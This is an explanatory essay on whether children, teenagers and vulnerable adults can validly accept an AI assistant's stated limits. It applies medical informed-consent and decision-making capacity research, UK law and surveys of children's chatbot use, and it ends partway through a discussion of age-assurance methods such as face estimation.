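# Whether minors and vulnerable users can consent to relying on AI assistants

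## What it means to accept an AI assistant's limits

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. People consult these programs about their health, money and private troubles, and the answers are sometimes wrong. Providers therefore warn that the assistant makes mistakes, that it is not a person and that users should not rely on it for certain decisions. When a user continues after the warning, the provider treats this as acceptance of limits, an agreement to rely on the assistant after learning what it cannot do or may get wrong. That acceptance may be invalid when the user is a child, is in a mental-health crisis or has dementia or another cognitive impairment. If so, the provider may owe the user more than a warning. Most of the concepts for judging this come from medicine, where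 philosophers, lawyers and doctors have argued since the 1970s about when a patient's consent is valid.

A disclosure is any notice, reminder or warning about an assistant's nature, limits or risks. When a user sees one and continues to use the assistant, the disclosure has three purposes. The first is to inform. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, describes them as a way to manage expectations and reduce over-reliance, but says their effectiveness is uncertain. The second is to obtain the user's authorisation, so that the reliance is something the user chose. The third is to move responsibility for errors from provider to user, which providers state explicitly in their contracts. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of providers' terms of service, Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and for use "SOLELY AT YOUR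 OWN RISK", while JetBrains, which makes programming tools, holds users "solely responsible" for what they submit.

The transfer of responsibility is only as valid as the user's authorisation, and the analogy with medical consent is imperfect. *Informed Consent* (Eyal, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that consent in medicine makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the patient. A surgeon who cuts without it, for example, commits battery. An AI provider commits no such obvious wrong, because it is the user who relies on the assistant. The user's consent would instead have to excuse the provider for exposing them to a risk that it created and could perhaps have reduced.

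### The elements of informed consent

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists the usual elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity (which it calls "competence") and consent itself. Beauchamp and Faden prefer a longer list, which adds the professional's recommendation and splits the last element into a decision and an authorisation. They mainly criticise people who stop at disclosure. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26 percent of those asked what informed consent meant mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. Most described it as explaining things to the patient. Beauchamp and Faden reply that a patient's silence after an explanation is not consent. An AI provider makes the same mistake as those physicians if it assumes that users have accepted a notice because it was displayed to them.

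Authorisation, in their account, takes more than going along with a proposal. The person must intend to permit something and know that he or she is doing so. A user who types the next message intends to get an answer and may be unaware of having authorised anything. Consent can be tacit. A patient who watches the nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has consented, because everyone in the room understands that holding still means agreeing to the injection. Eyal reports the objection that silence expresses consent only where such a convention exists. Users and providers probably share no such convention about continuing to type beneath a warning.

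Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. On one view, the purpose of disclosure is comprehension, so a patient who has missed a serious risk has not validly consented. Others, including Sreenivasan, Millum and Bromwich, hold that consent can stand despite poor comprehension if whoever sought it gave the person a fair chance to understand and committed no fraud. The second view suits providers better, since a short, visible, honest notice would satisfy it. But it is attractive because of cases where a patient could have followed a simple explanation and did not bother, and it has much less appeal when a user could not have followed the notice however hard they tried. Eyal points out that a doctor who discovers a misunderstanding about a crucial risk has to explain again, even if the first explanation was excellent.

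Voluntariness is less of a problem, at least on the usual definition of coercion as a threat to make someone worse off, because providers do not threaten their users. But some users lack decent alternatives, such as a person with nobody else to talk to at night, and scholars disagree about whether this makes their consent less voluntary. Miller and Wertheimer think that consent stops being voluntary only when the offer itself takes options away, which an assistant seldom does. Feinberg, among others, thinks that lacking a decent alternative makes consent somewhat less voluntary, no matter who is to blame for the lack.

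### Four abilities and a statute

Capacity is the element most likely to fail in children and vulnerable adults. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make one particular decision at one particular time. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum gave the most influential account of it in 1998, and Hawkins and Charland (2008, revised 2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, go through its four abilities:

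- Understanding is a basic grasp of the facts that bear on the decision.
- Appreciation is the recognition that those facts apply to oneself. Hawkins and Charland describe a confused elderly woman who could repeat her surgeons' warning that her feet were gangrenous and then talked about what she would do once they had healed. She understood the warning and did not believe it was about her.
- Reasoning is the ability to work with the information, chiefly by weighing risks and benefits and comparing consequences.
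- Expressing a choice means getting the decision across to someone else, by any means.

*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* notes that all four abilities come in degrees, but the verdict on capacity is yes or no because somebody has to have the final say. Assessors look at how the person decides, regardless of whether they like the outcome, and a diagnosis alone doesn't settle whether someone has capacity. The standard also can't be very high, because a test that most ordinary adults fail is no use for determining who may decide. Hawkins and Charland, for example, mention a richer notion of appreciation that requires the person to imagine what each possible future would feel like, and observe that most people are bad at this.

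In England and Wales, Part 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar test. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding.

| Grisso and Appelbaum | Mental Capacity Act | Difference |
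|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Understand | Under the Act, understanding a suitable explanation is enough, for instance one in simple language or with pictures |
| No separate item | Retain | Holding the information for a short time can be enough |
| Appreciation | No separate item | Some researchers read it into "use" |
| Reasoning | Use or weigh | Little difference in practice |
| Expressing a choice | Communicate | Little difference; the Act allows any means |

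The drafters of the Act deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but the omission makes less difference than it seems to. When *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the reasons courts gave in their judgments under the Act, appreciation was the largest category.

A bigger difference is that the Act applies only when the inability is caused by an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. The practitioners' guide *Case law and the process of assessing mental capacity adults* quotes this condition. The four abilities have no such condition. A healthy adult who misreads a notice in a hurry therefore has capacity under the Act, but their acceptance may still be defective because they did not understand the notice.

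### Who may consent, and to what

Both tests assess the individual, whereas a status rule settles who can consent by a fixed fact, usually age. One law can use both approaches. Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires capacity to be decided person by person, on the balance of probabilities, but with one exception it also bars the use of the Act's powers over anyone under 16. Status rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they give the wrong result for some individuals. Beauchamp and Faden give the example of a teenager who agrees to a treatment with full understanding and good sense, but whose agreement is legally ineffective, apart from the limited exceptions in "mature minor" laws. The opposite error occurs when an adult taps "I agree" without reading, which counts as effective consent under the institution's rules but authorises nothing in the fuller sense.

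A child who cannot give legally sufficient consent may still give assent, which is the child's own agreement and counts for something without being sufficient. A parent or guardian may also authorise the decision, which is called parental permission. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, insist that neither is interchangeable with the child's own valid consent. For example, a mother's permission for her son to use an assistant does not make him any better at noticing a bad answer.

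Koliou and colleagues find that "consent for medical AI" covers three separate issues: consent to the treatment, whether the patient needs to know about the AI's part in the advice, and the lawful processing of personal data. Consumer assistants also combine different kinds of consent. By tapping once at sign-up, a user may enter into a contract, permit the company to process their messages and, supposedly, accept the risk of wrong answers. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) separates the first two, distinguishing agreement to terms of service from an opt-in to a particular use of data, which the user can later withdraw. Consent to relying on the assistant is separate from both. Lawful consent to data processing does not show that the user knows the assistant can be wrong about medicines, and contract law has its own rules about who can be bound.

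### Why the standard is often said to rise with the stakes

Many people think a patient needs less capacity to choose between two similar antibiotics than to refuse life-saving treatment. In Re T, an English court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The argument is that an assessor can err by overruling a person who is able to decide or by failing to protect a person who is not. The second mistake gets worse as the possible harm grows, so the assessor should require more ability before accepting a riskier choice. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, several hospital psychiatrists described raising the threshold as the risk increased.

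The objection to a sliding standard, which requires more ability for riskier choices, is that a person's ability does not depend on the stakes. Hawkins and Charland give the example of a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. If her place at chef school depends on the next one, her chance of failure is still one in ten. A sliding standard also has the odd result that the same patient may be able to accept a treatment but unable to refuse it. And it invites paternalism, since an assessor who dislikes a choice can call it risky and raise the standard until the patient fails.

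Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that take a position on this question. Of these, 22 supported a threshold that rises with risk, 12 wanted a fixed threshold but stronger evidence that the person meets it when the risk is high, and 7 rejected both ideas. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) favors requiring stronger evidence, explicitly to avoid the odd result about accepting and refusing.

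The choice between the first two positions matters less for AI assistants than it does in a hospital. A user may accept the notice once, then ask about a recipe on Monday and a chest pain on Thursday. If the threshold rises, the acceptance may be valid for the recipe but not for the chest pain. If only the evidence must improve, the provider has the same problem on Thursday, because its only evidence is a tap on a screen. The worry about paternalism is also weaker. In a hospital, the risky choice is usually to refuse treatment, and a patient found to lack capacity can be treated against their will. With an assistant, the risky choice is usually to rely on it, and the worst a cautious provider can do is withhold an answer, which harms someone who has nowhere else to ask but doesn't force anything on them.

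### A healthy adult reads the notice

Suppose a healthy woman of forty sees a notice one evening that reads "This assistant can be wrong, is not a person and cannot get help for you". She then asks the assistant whether a rash that developed after she started a new antibiotic can wait until morning. The decision to assess is whether to rely on the reply.

A user of a health assistant understands its notice if she can explain in her own words that a reply may be false even if it reads well, that software writes it and no nurse checks it, and that she will have to phone for help herself if things get worse. If she thinks "can be wrong" means only an occasional spelling mistake, she has not understood that the reply may be false. She does not need to know how the software works, because a disclosure has to cover only what a reasonable person needs in order to choose.

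Appreciation requires her to apply all this to the reply on her screen. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, clinical instruments mostly test appreciation by asking whether the person acknowledges the illness and the options, or can foresee what may follow from the choice. In her case, that means recognising that if the assistant tells her to wait and is wrong, nobody will notice. Healthy people often fail to do this. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that warnings given at enrolment fail predictably, because users forget them or assume they don't apply to the current exchange. Such a user does a milder version of what the woman with gangrenous feet did, but the user could apply the warning if reminded of it. Her capacity is intact, but because she has not applied the warning, her acceptance of this particular reply is doubtful.

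Her reasoning is sound if she can weigh the convenience of an instant answer against the harm of a wrong one, and compare both with calling a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor. She may still decide to trust the assistant, and even if others think that choice foolish, it does not prove that she lacks capacity.

Expressing a choice seems easy for her because she can type, but her question shows only that she wants an answer. It doesn't show whether she means to act on the answer or to treat it as one opinion and call the pharmacist anyway.

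So she has capacity, and if she applied the notice to her own question, her acceptance is about as good as such a notice can make it. But she still does not know how large a risk she is accepting, because the notice contains nothing about how often the assistant errs or on which subjects.

Making her click "I understand" would add little. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers worked with AI-written paragraphs. Those in the warning groups had to acknowledge a pop-up about how AI can alter their writing, once before editing the AI's text and again before choosing a final version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text (23.1 percent without a warning) or on how often they preferred it to their own (57.8 percent). The paper concludes that ignorance of the distortions is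 unlikely to explain the preference. The result is equally consistent with writers acknowledging the warning but not applying it to the paragraph in front of them. Polishing a paragraph is also low-stakes, and people may attend more closely to a warning about their health.

### What the clinic has and the chat window lacks

A doctor explaining an operation can see when a patient looks confused, but nobody watches a user read an AI assistant's disclaimer. Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, report that legal acceptance of online consent remains limited in many European countries, partly because no one observes the patient directly. Their review of 27 studies found that digital tools can improve understanding, but those tools prepare patients for a decision that a clinician oversees. Koliou and colleagues add that asking patients to explain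 the information back improves comprehension but cannot by itself establish capacity when software runs the exercise. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations with chatbots, both users and professionals asked for something close to informed consent before a person becomes deeply engaged, and the professionals wanted more than a generic disclaimer.

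Consent to an operation covers one operation, but a user decides whether to rely on an AI assistant with every message, and may be calm in one and desperate in the next. *Consent, decisional capacity and guardianship in mental health research* recommends assessing capacity at several points because it varies within the same person over time. Accepting an assistant's limits once, at sign-up, resembles giving blanket consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, which Eyal notes bioethicists usually frown on. Repeating a notice about those limits under every reply is a weak remedy if the wording never changes with the question.

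The product also changes, and a new release can make different mistakes under the same name. Koliou and colleagues want clinics to record the model version and reassess it after important updates. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* goes further, arguing that starting to use an assistant in one configuration cannot count as consent to another that the developer introduced unilaterally. It holds that the developer must tell users about any change that matters to them and explain it, early enough for them to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

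## Judging whether a child or teenager understands those limits

The healthy woman of forty could understand her assistant's notice, and the only doubt was whether she applied it. A child may be unable to understand such a notice or to apply it. Since the early 1980s psychologists have tested the age at which children can make their own decisions, mostly about medical treatment and research. None of the capacity studies described here involved an AI assistant, so any age for accepting an assistant's limits that is based on them is an inference from medicine. Surveys of what children believe about chatbots provide more direct but cruder evidence.

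### What minors ask assistants

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, conducted for the country's online safety regulator. Of these, 78 percent had used an AI assistant and 8 percent a companion chatbot, which the survey defined as one marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. Companies market assistants as tools for tasks and learning, but half of the children who used them had done so for personal or social reasons. Among users of either kind of chatbot, 33 percent had asked for advice about their physical health and 20 percent about their mental health. Six percent said a chatbot had given them harmful advice, but this excludes any harmful advice they mistook for good advice. The children came from an online panel and took part through their parents, so some may have withheld information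 about their chatbot use.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and breaks down the answers by age.

| Share of children, in percent (Common Sense Media) | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot (all children) | 58 | 71 | 77 |
| Use AI for schoolwork (AI users) | 74 | 91 | 94 |
| Use AI for advice about their health or body (AI users) | 42 | 60 | 75 |
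| Use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems (AI users) | 29 | 39 | 48 |
| Would ask a chatbot first about their health or body (all children) | 9 | 11 | 19 |

"AI" in this survey includes the summaries that search engines put above their results, so some of the health advice came from a search page rather than a conversation. Pew Research Center (2026) found that just over half of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, but only 12 percent had got emotional support from them. Common Sense Media's figures for discussing feelings are much higher, probably because its question covers any discussion of a personal problem and its percentages exclude children who never use AI.

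European surveys show use at least as high. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union platform, reports that 94 percent of 500 respondents aged 11 to 17 use chatbots, and 19 percent flirt with them. In Britain, a poll for the telecoms company Vodafone, described in The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 81 percent of 11- to 16-year-olds use chatbots, and 86 percent said they had acted on a chatbot's advice.

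### The ages at which capacity appears

In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, Weithorn and Campbell (1982) questioned 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 about hypothetical treatments. One question, reproduced in *Child's assent in research*, was what happens if a person taking insulin misses an injection. They scored the answers against four legal standards of capacity. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood and reasoned about the information less well, but the treatments they preferred were as reasonable as those the older groups chose.

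That last result is a reason not to judge children's understanding by their choices. A nine-year-old who uses an assistant sensibly may be copying a family habit without having understood the notice. Weithorn and Campbell did conclude that nine-year-olds can take a meaningful part in decisions about their own health care, which supports asking for their assent. *Child's assent in research* also lists a 1991 study by Abramovitch and colleagues, who found that most children as young as five could understand what a simple study would involve if someone explained it clearly.

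*Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) discusses the team's earlier study of 161 child patients in the Netherlands, which gives more exact ages. The children were deciding whether to take part in medical research. The researchers scored the four abilities using a semi-structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, and compared the results with experts' judgments. Children aged 11.2 and over generally had the capacity to decide, children aged 9.6 and under did not, and those in between were in transition. Age explained the most difference between children, followed by intelligence.

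Hein and colleagues expected riskier and more complicated decisions to demand more of a child, but their data did not confirm this. If the same held for assistants, a child who could accept an assistant's limits for homework could also accept them for a health question, and the only reason to raise the standard with the stakes would be the moral argument for caution. The result comes from one sample, though, and they say it needs to be replicated. They also found that parents judged their own children capable more readily than the experts did.

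The precision of "11.2" is a little misleading, because someone has to choose the threshold for competence and assessors disagree about individual children. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes a study by Koelch and colleagues of 12 children aged 7 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or oppositional defiant disorder. Clinicians judged all of them capable, but none were capable according to the MacArthur interview. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot study with 17 young people eligible for a genetic test, found the opposite pattern. There, 16 passed the interview, but experts judged only 12 competent. Both samples are tiny, but they show that even trained assessors who meet the child can reach opposite conclusions.

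Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) called the empirical foundation for claims about minors' capacities fragile, and they included Weithorn and Campbell's study in that foundation. The later Dutch work strengthens it for one type of decision, but Hein and colleagues still recommend requiring consent from both the child and the parents from age 12 until adulthood, and assessing children individually between 10 and 12. A provider that relied on their research to accept a 12-year-old's consent alone would be going further than they do.

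### Calm decisions and upset ones

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which logical thinking depends on, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself when something is emotional, exciting or risky. The data set includes an intelligence test, a planning puzzle, choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and a measure of resistance to peer influence. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, and psychosocial maturity only after 18. Icenogle and colleagues conclude that the law could reasonably set one age for decisions that mostly need reasoning and a later one for decisions that also need self-restraint.

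The gap between reasoning and self-restraint doesn't appear in every country. In *Coming of Age*, a dissertation on the same sample, Icenogle (2018) reports that in some countries, such as Kenya or Jordan, one or both measures showed no discernible pattern with age. In others, self-restraint matured at the same time as reasoning or before it. She defends separate ages "at least in the U.S." and says it is unclear whether the results should guide policy elsewhere. An assistant used in many countries therefore can't assume the same gap in all of them.

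The Dutch age of about 11 and the international age of about 16 are compatible because the studies measured different things. Hein and colleagues looked for the age at which children decide well enough, and Icenogle and colleagues for the age at which people stop improving. A 12-year-old can therefore decide well enough and still keep improving for years.

The circumstances of the Dutch decisions also matter, because families considering a medical study have time to review the information and discuss it. Hein and colleagues say that this usually produces "cold" decisions, made at a low level of arousal. They expect treatment decisions made under time pressure or serious risk to be "hot" more often, with intuition replacing careful thought. They also suspect that a child who decides well about research may handle a stressful encounter with other children much less well.

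A child alone with an assistant has none of that support. Suppose a 15-year-old girl reads the notice while setting up an account on a Saturday afternoon. She could probably explain then that the assistant can be wrong and is not a person. At one in the morning the following week, after a quarrel with her closest friend, she asks the assistant whether anyone would miss her if she changed schools. Her understanding on Saturday doesn't show that she can keep those facts in mind now, while the assistant is being kind to her. The hour matters because the people who would normally slow her down are asleep, but a late hour alone doesn't prove that a teenager's judgment is impaired, since a calm 16-year-old may be revising for an exam at midnight.

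Many young people do use assistants when they are in this state. Etzioni's *What kids tell chatbots but not you* cites a RAND estimate that 8.2 million Americans between 12 and 21, almost a fifth of the age group, have turned to a chatbot while sad, angry or nervous. The group includes young adults, and being nervous is not the same as being in crisis, but 63 percent of these users told no one, so most had no adult involved.

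Some researchers think an AI assistant can add to the social and emotional influences that impair teenagers' judgement. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) summarises research in which teenagers reason well in neutral settings but take more risks when social feedback, strong emotion or immediate rewards are involved. It argues that teenagers will relate to conversational AI socially whether or not its developers intend it, and that many systems reply instantly and tend to reassure and agree. A reassuring reply could then affect a teenager somewhat as a friend's approval does. This is plausible, but the classic research on peer influence looked at the influence of other young people, not software, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

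For a provider, the ages found in studies of calm children are therefore best read as minimums. A child probably has to be at least that old before acceptance could be valid under good conditions, but those ages don't establish whether acceptance is valid when the child is writing while upset.

### Gillick competence and the mature minor

Medical law sometimes makes exceptions to age rules for young people who are mature enough to decide for themselves. In England and Wales, a child under 16 who shows enough understanding and maturity can consent to a treatment without a parent. Lawyers call this Gillick competence, after a 1985 House of Lords case. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, point out that it is mainly a right to say yes, because parents or a court may still override a refusal if the treatment is in the child's best interests. In the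 United States, the mature-minor doctrine plays a similar role where the law recognises it. National Register's *Involving Minors in Decisions About Medical and Mental Health Care* (2021), training material for psychologists, describes the doctrine as covering a minor intelligent enough to understand and appreciate the consequences of the proposed treatment. On that description, it covers refusal as well as consent.

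There is a decent case for extending these doctrines to AI assistants. Some 14-year-olds understand a chatbot's failings better than their parents do, and a fixed age limit treats them unfairly. Most American states also let minors consent to certain kinds of care, usually reproductive or mental health care, without their parents. A teenager who cannot raise a health worry at home has a similar reason to want an assistant's answer, and some of these teenagers could understand a notice.

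Both doctrines need an assessor, which is difficult to provide for AI assistants. A doctor who applies the Gillick test meets the child, asks about one treatment and can follow up on the answers. An assistant's provider has millions of users it never meets, and it sees only text. It could set a quiz, but a child can guess, try again or get help from someone older.

Accuracy is also a problem, even with a good instrument. Hein and colleagues report a specificity of 90 percent for the MacArthur interview in children aged 11.2 and over, so it wrongly passed about one in ten of those who lacked capacity. With the same accuracy, a service that tested a million children who lacked capacity would pass about 100,000 of them, and an automatic quiz would probably do worse than a trained interviewer. Hospital staff may notice such mistakes later, but a chatbot service usually has nobody to do this.

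The people who judge a child's understanding may also be biased. Hein and colleagues cite research in which doctors and researchers tended to find a child capable when the child's decision matched what they thought was best for the child. A company that earns money when people use its assistant has a stronger motive than a doctor to find its users capable.

What a minor consents to also differs between medicine and AI assistants. Before asking whether a 14-year-old can consent, a doctor has normally examined the patient and concluded that the treatment is worth offering. Allen and colleagues stress that healthcare practitioners must act in the child's best interests. A Gillick-competent girl's consent therefore adds to a professional judgment that already protects her. When she accepts an assistant's limits, no professional has decided that relying on its next answer would be good for her,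 so her acceptance alone has to justify the reliance, which the Gillick doctrine never required of a child's consent.

Allen and colleagues come closest to applying the test to AI. They imagine a hospital chatbot that explains an operation to a child. Children under 16 would need a parent's consent to use it, except that a Gillick-competent child could decide whether to involve the parents, and 16- and 17-year-olds could agree for themselves. Clinicians would still assess capacity. Allen and colleagues set aside the option of having software do this because such assessments are nuanced and legally protected. The case for letting a consumer assistant make that judgment, with no clinician involved, is much weaker.

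Part of the doctrine still applies here, namely its attention to what the individual has actually understood. A provider can use a user's own words as evidence that he hasn't understood. If a boy of 15 writes "you're my doctor now, so I'll do what you tell me", he has shown that he doesn't appreciate the notice, and his acceptance fails even if he is old enough. A provider can much less safely infer that a user does understand, because a ten-year-old who writes "I know you can be wrong" may only be repeating what was on the screen.

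### What children believe about chatbots

A notice has less effect on a reader who already believes the opposite. Common Sense Media's survey asked children whether AI "can tell the difference between things that are true and things that are false". Only 35 percent correctly answered that it can't, and most of those chose "probably false" rather than "definitely false". The rest gave the wrong answer or did not know.

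Whether an assistant can tell true from false is a blunt question. Assistants are often right, so a child might reasonably answer yes and mean that they usually can. But that child still has the wrong starting assumption when reading a notice that warns of mistakes. Only 51 percent of the children had heard from their school or a teacher how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

Many children also trust chatbots' advice. The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI* reports research by the British organisation Internet Matters, in which 40 percent of the children who used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice. The share was 50 percent among vulnerable children, defined as those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. These are the children whose capacity a provider has most reason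 to question.

The evidence on feelings is more mixed. HerFamily's *Children using AI chatbots for advice*, which describes research for Vodafone, reports that 39 percent of children think chatbots can understand emotions the same way people do. The confusion predates today's chatbots. The University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities* describes a study in which about two in three primary-school pupils thought devices such as Alexa might have feelings or make their own decisions. The Edinburgh pupils were young and many were unsure, so their answers don't apply directly to teenagers using ChatGPT.

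The finding that some young people see chatbots as friends is the most quoted and probably the hardest to interpret. In the British Vodafone poll, 31 percent of users agreed that a chatbot was like a friend, and Neugnot-Cerioli cites an Internet Matters figure of 35 percent for the feeling of "talking to a friend". A teenager can say this while knowing that the chatbot is software, just as a reader can feel close to a character in a novel. VotesforSchools' *Would you trust emotional advice from AI?* (2026) reports that in an earlier vote among nearly 48,000 pupils, the 11-to-16 age group recognised the dangers of such one-sided relationships. Young people are also divided. Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) found that 41 percent think AI can be a great source of emotional support and 45 percent worry about people their age getting really close to it.

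Most of these figures come from agree-or-disagree questions. They show what children will endorse, but they are poor evidence of whether a child can explain how a chatbot goes wrong. To test that, a researcher would have to ask the child to explain the notice in their own words, as the MacArthur interview does with a medical study.

*New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors*, an article on the parenting site Scary Mommy, says surveys have shown that children aged 11 to 16 "can't really articulate what AI is" and that many think chatbots have human-like consciousness and emotions. It names no survey. The British Vodafone poll covers the same ages and may be the source, but its reported findings concern use, friendship and advice, and nothing confirms the connection. The claim about emotions at least resembles Vodafone's 39 percent figure, but the claim that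 children can't say what AI is has no identifiable source, so it isn't reliable as a research finding.

Some older evidence points the other way. Langreo (2024) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,510 American children aged 9 to 17, most of whom could say what they thought AI was and what it could do before the researchers described it to them. One child called it "able to learn and train to do specific tasks". That is a fair definition, but it doesn't mention mistakes. A child could give it and still believe everything a chatbot writes. Another child might be unable to define AI but know from experience that it gets things wrong, which is what the notice is meant to convey.

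### The notice at nine, thirteen and sixteen

Three young people see the same notice that the forty-year-old woman read, "This assistant can be wrong, is not a person and cannot get help for you". Each asks the assistant what causes the tides, for homework. On another day, each asks the woman's question, whether a rash that appeared after starting a new antibiotic can wait until morning.

The nine-year-old boy can read the words. To apply them to his homework, he has to doubt a fluent explanation of something he knows nothing about, and the clinical studies give little reason to expect that he can. He is below the age at which Hein and colleagues found capacity, and the nine-year-olds in Weithorn and Campbell's study had trouble with both understanding and reasoning. His acceptance is not valid, though his assent still matters. The harm from one wrong answer is small, because a teacher will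 probably correct it.

With the rash, the same boy has to realise that "cannot get help for you" means he has to get help himself, and then judge whether he needs it. The medical evidence is most relevant here because psychologists have asked children of his age similar questions, and it clearly indicates that he lacks capacity. In practice he will probably tell a parent. But if he asks the assistant and believes its answer, the provider cannot rely on his acceptance of the notice.

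Based on the Dutch findings, a thirteen-year-old girl is old enough to understand the notice if it is clear and she is calm. Her acceptance is probably valid, at least for a question about tides. This conclusion applies medical research to an easier decision, which is safer than applying it to a harder one. But in the belief surveys, many children of about her age thought AI could tell true from false, and five words about being wrong may not change that belief.

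Using AI for homework also carries a risk that the notice doesn't mention. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) describe children who copied AI-written text or asked for complete answers before trying to apply what they had learned. In Common Sense Media's survey, 16 percent of the children who use AI for homework have difficulty starting or finishing it without AI. Even a correct answer about the tides can therefore set back her learning. She hasn't accepted that risk, because nobody told her about it, and she is badly placed to judge risks of this type. Hein and colleagues cite research which found that adolescents generally can't fully appreciate the long-term consequences of their choices until the age of 21.

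Her question about the rash is harder. The Dutch result on risk suggests that higher stakes alone don't put the decision beyond her. But the children in that research had time to think and an adult to explain things, while she is itching at ten at night and hoping the assistant will tell her to wait, so that she needn't wake her father. No study has measured how well a 13-year-old remembers a notice in that situation. Given the harm a wrong answer could do her, a provider should not treat her acceptance as valid.

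The 16-year-old boy reasons about as well as an adult. His acceptance of an answer about the tides is as good as the woman's. If he is calm when he asks about the rash, he is in nearly the same position as she is, and either of them may forget to apply the notice. Allen and colleagues treat 16- and 17-year-olds as presumed to have capacity to consent for themselves, even to the use of a hospital chatbot. If he is frightened, the maturity gap becomes relevant, and he may follow a comforting answer that he would have questioned when calm, as frightened adults also do. Icenogle and colleagues extend their warning about heated decisions to young adults, so turning 18 will not make his acceptance of a reply he reads in a panic reliable.

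All three may type the same question about the rash, and the provider cannot tell from the wording which of them is asking.

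## Finding out whether a user is a minor

To treat the nine-year-old's question about his rash differently from the 16-year-old's, a provider has to find out roughly how old each boy is. Age assurance is the general term for any method of doing this, whether by asking the user, checking an identity document, estimating age from a face or voice, inferring it from behaviour, or receiving a signal from a device or app store. The industry has not agreed on its vocabulary. OpenAI calls its system "age prediction", while Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classes it as inference from behaviour. An international standard and Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial have both tried to establish common terms.

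*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes European Commission guidelines under which a method's acceptability depends on its accuracy, but also on whether it works outside the laboratory, how easily children can get round it, how far it intrudes on privacy and whether it excludes some people.

### Asking the user, and checking documents

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date or ticks a box. This barely intrudes on privacy and excludes no adults, but it fails whenever a child lies, and the provider can't tell from its records how often that happens. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis of a bill on age signals, concludes that self-declaration provides no real verification. Lueks and colleagues report that in Britain a box that reads "I am over 18" is explicitly insufficient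 for a site with pornography.

A declared age is much better evidence when it is low. Few adults have any reason to claim to be 14, so a provider can usually believe a user who does, but it learns very little from a user who claims to be 30. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 automatically gets a version of ChatGPT with extra protections.

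In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the document's photograph. A genuine document gives an exact birth date, so errors come from forged documents and documents that belong to someone else. The selfie is meant to catch borrowed documents, but a 14-year-old can still ask an older brother to complete the whole check and hand back the phone.

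Checking identity documents is the most intrusive method. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that people would have to send documents to potentially dozens of platforms, and that many people, including many adolescents, have no suitable document. Lueks and colleagues say that in the European Union, demanding documents for every online service would typically be disproportionate where the use of data carries little risk. They also point out that the company checking ages handles personal data itself, so it may need to know whether a user is old enough to consent before it can find out how old the user is.

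### Estimating age from a face or a voice

Face estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing to identify them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public test of this software. One of its scenarios, Challenge 25, is modelled on shops that ask for identification from any customer who looks under 25, even though the legal age is lower. This margin allows for errors, since a 17-year-old whom the software estimates to be 21 will still be sent to the identity check. In *daon 001*, NIST's results page for one algorithm, a false positive occurs when the software estimates that someone below the challenge age is at or above it.

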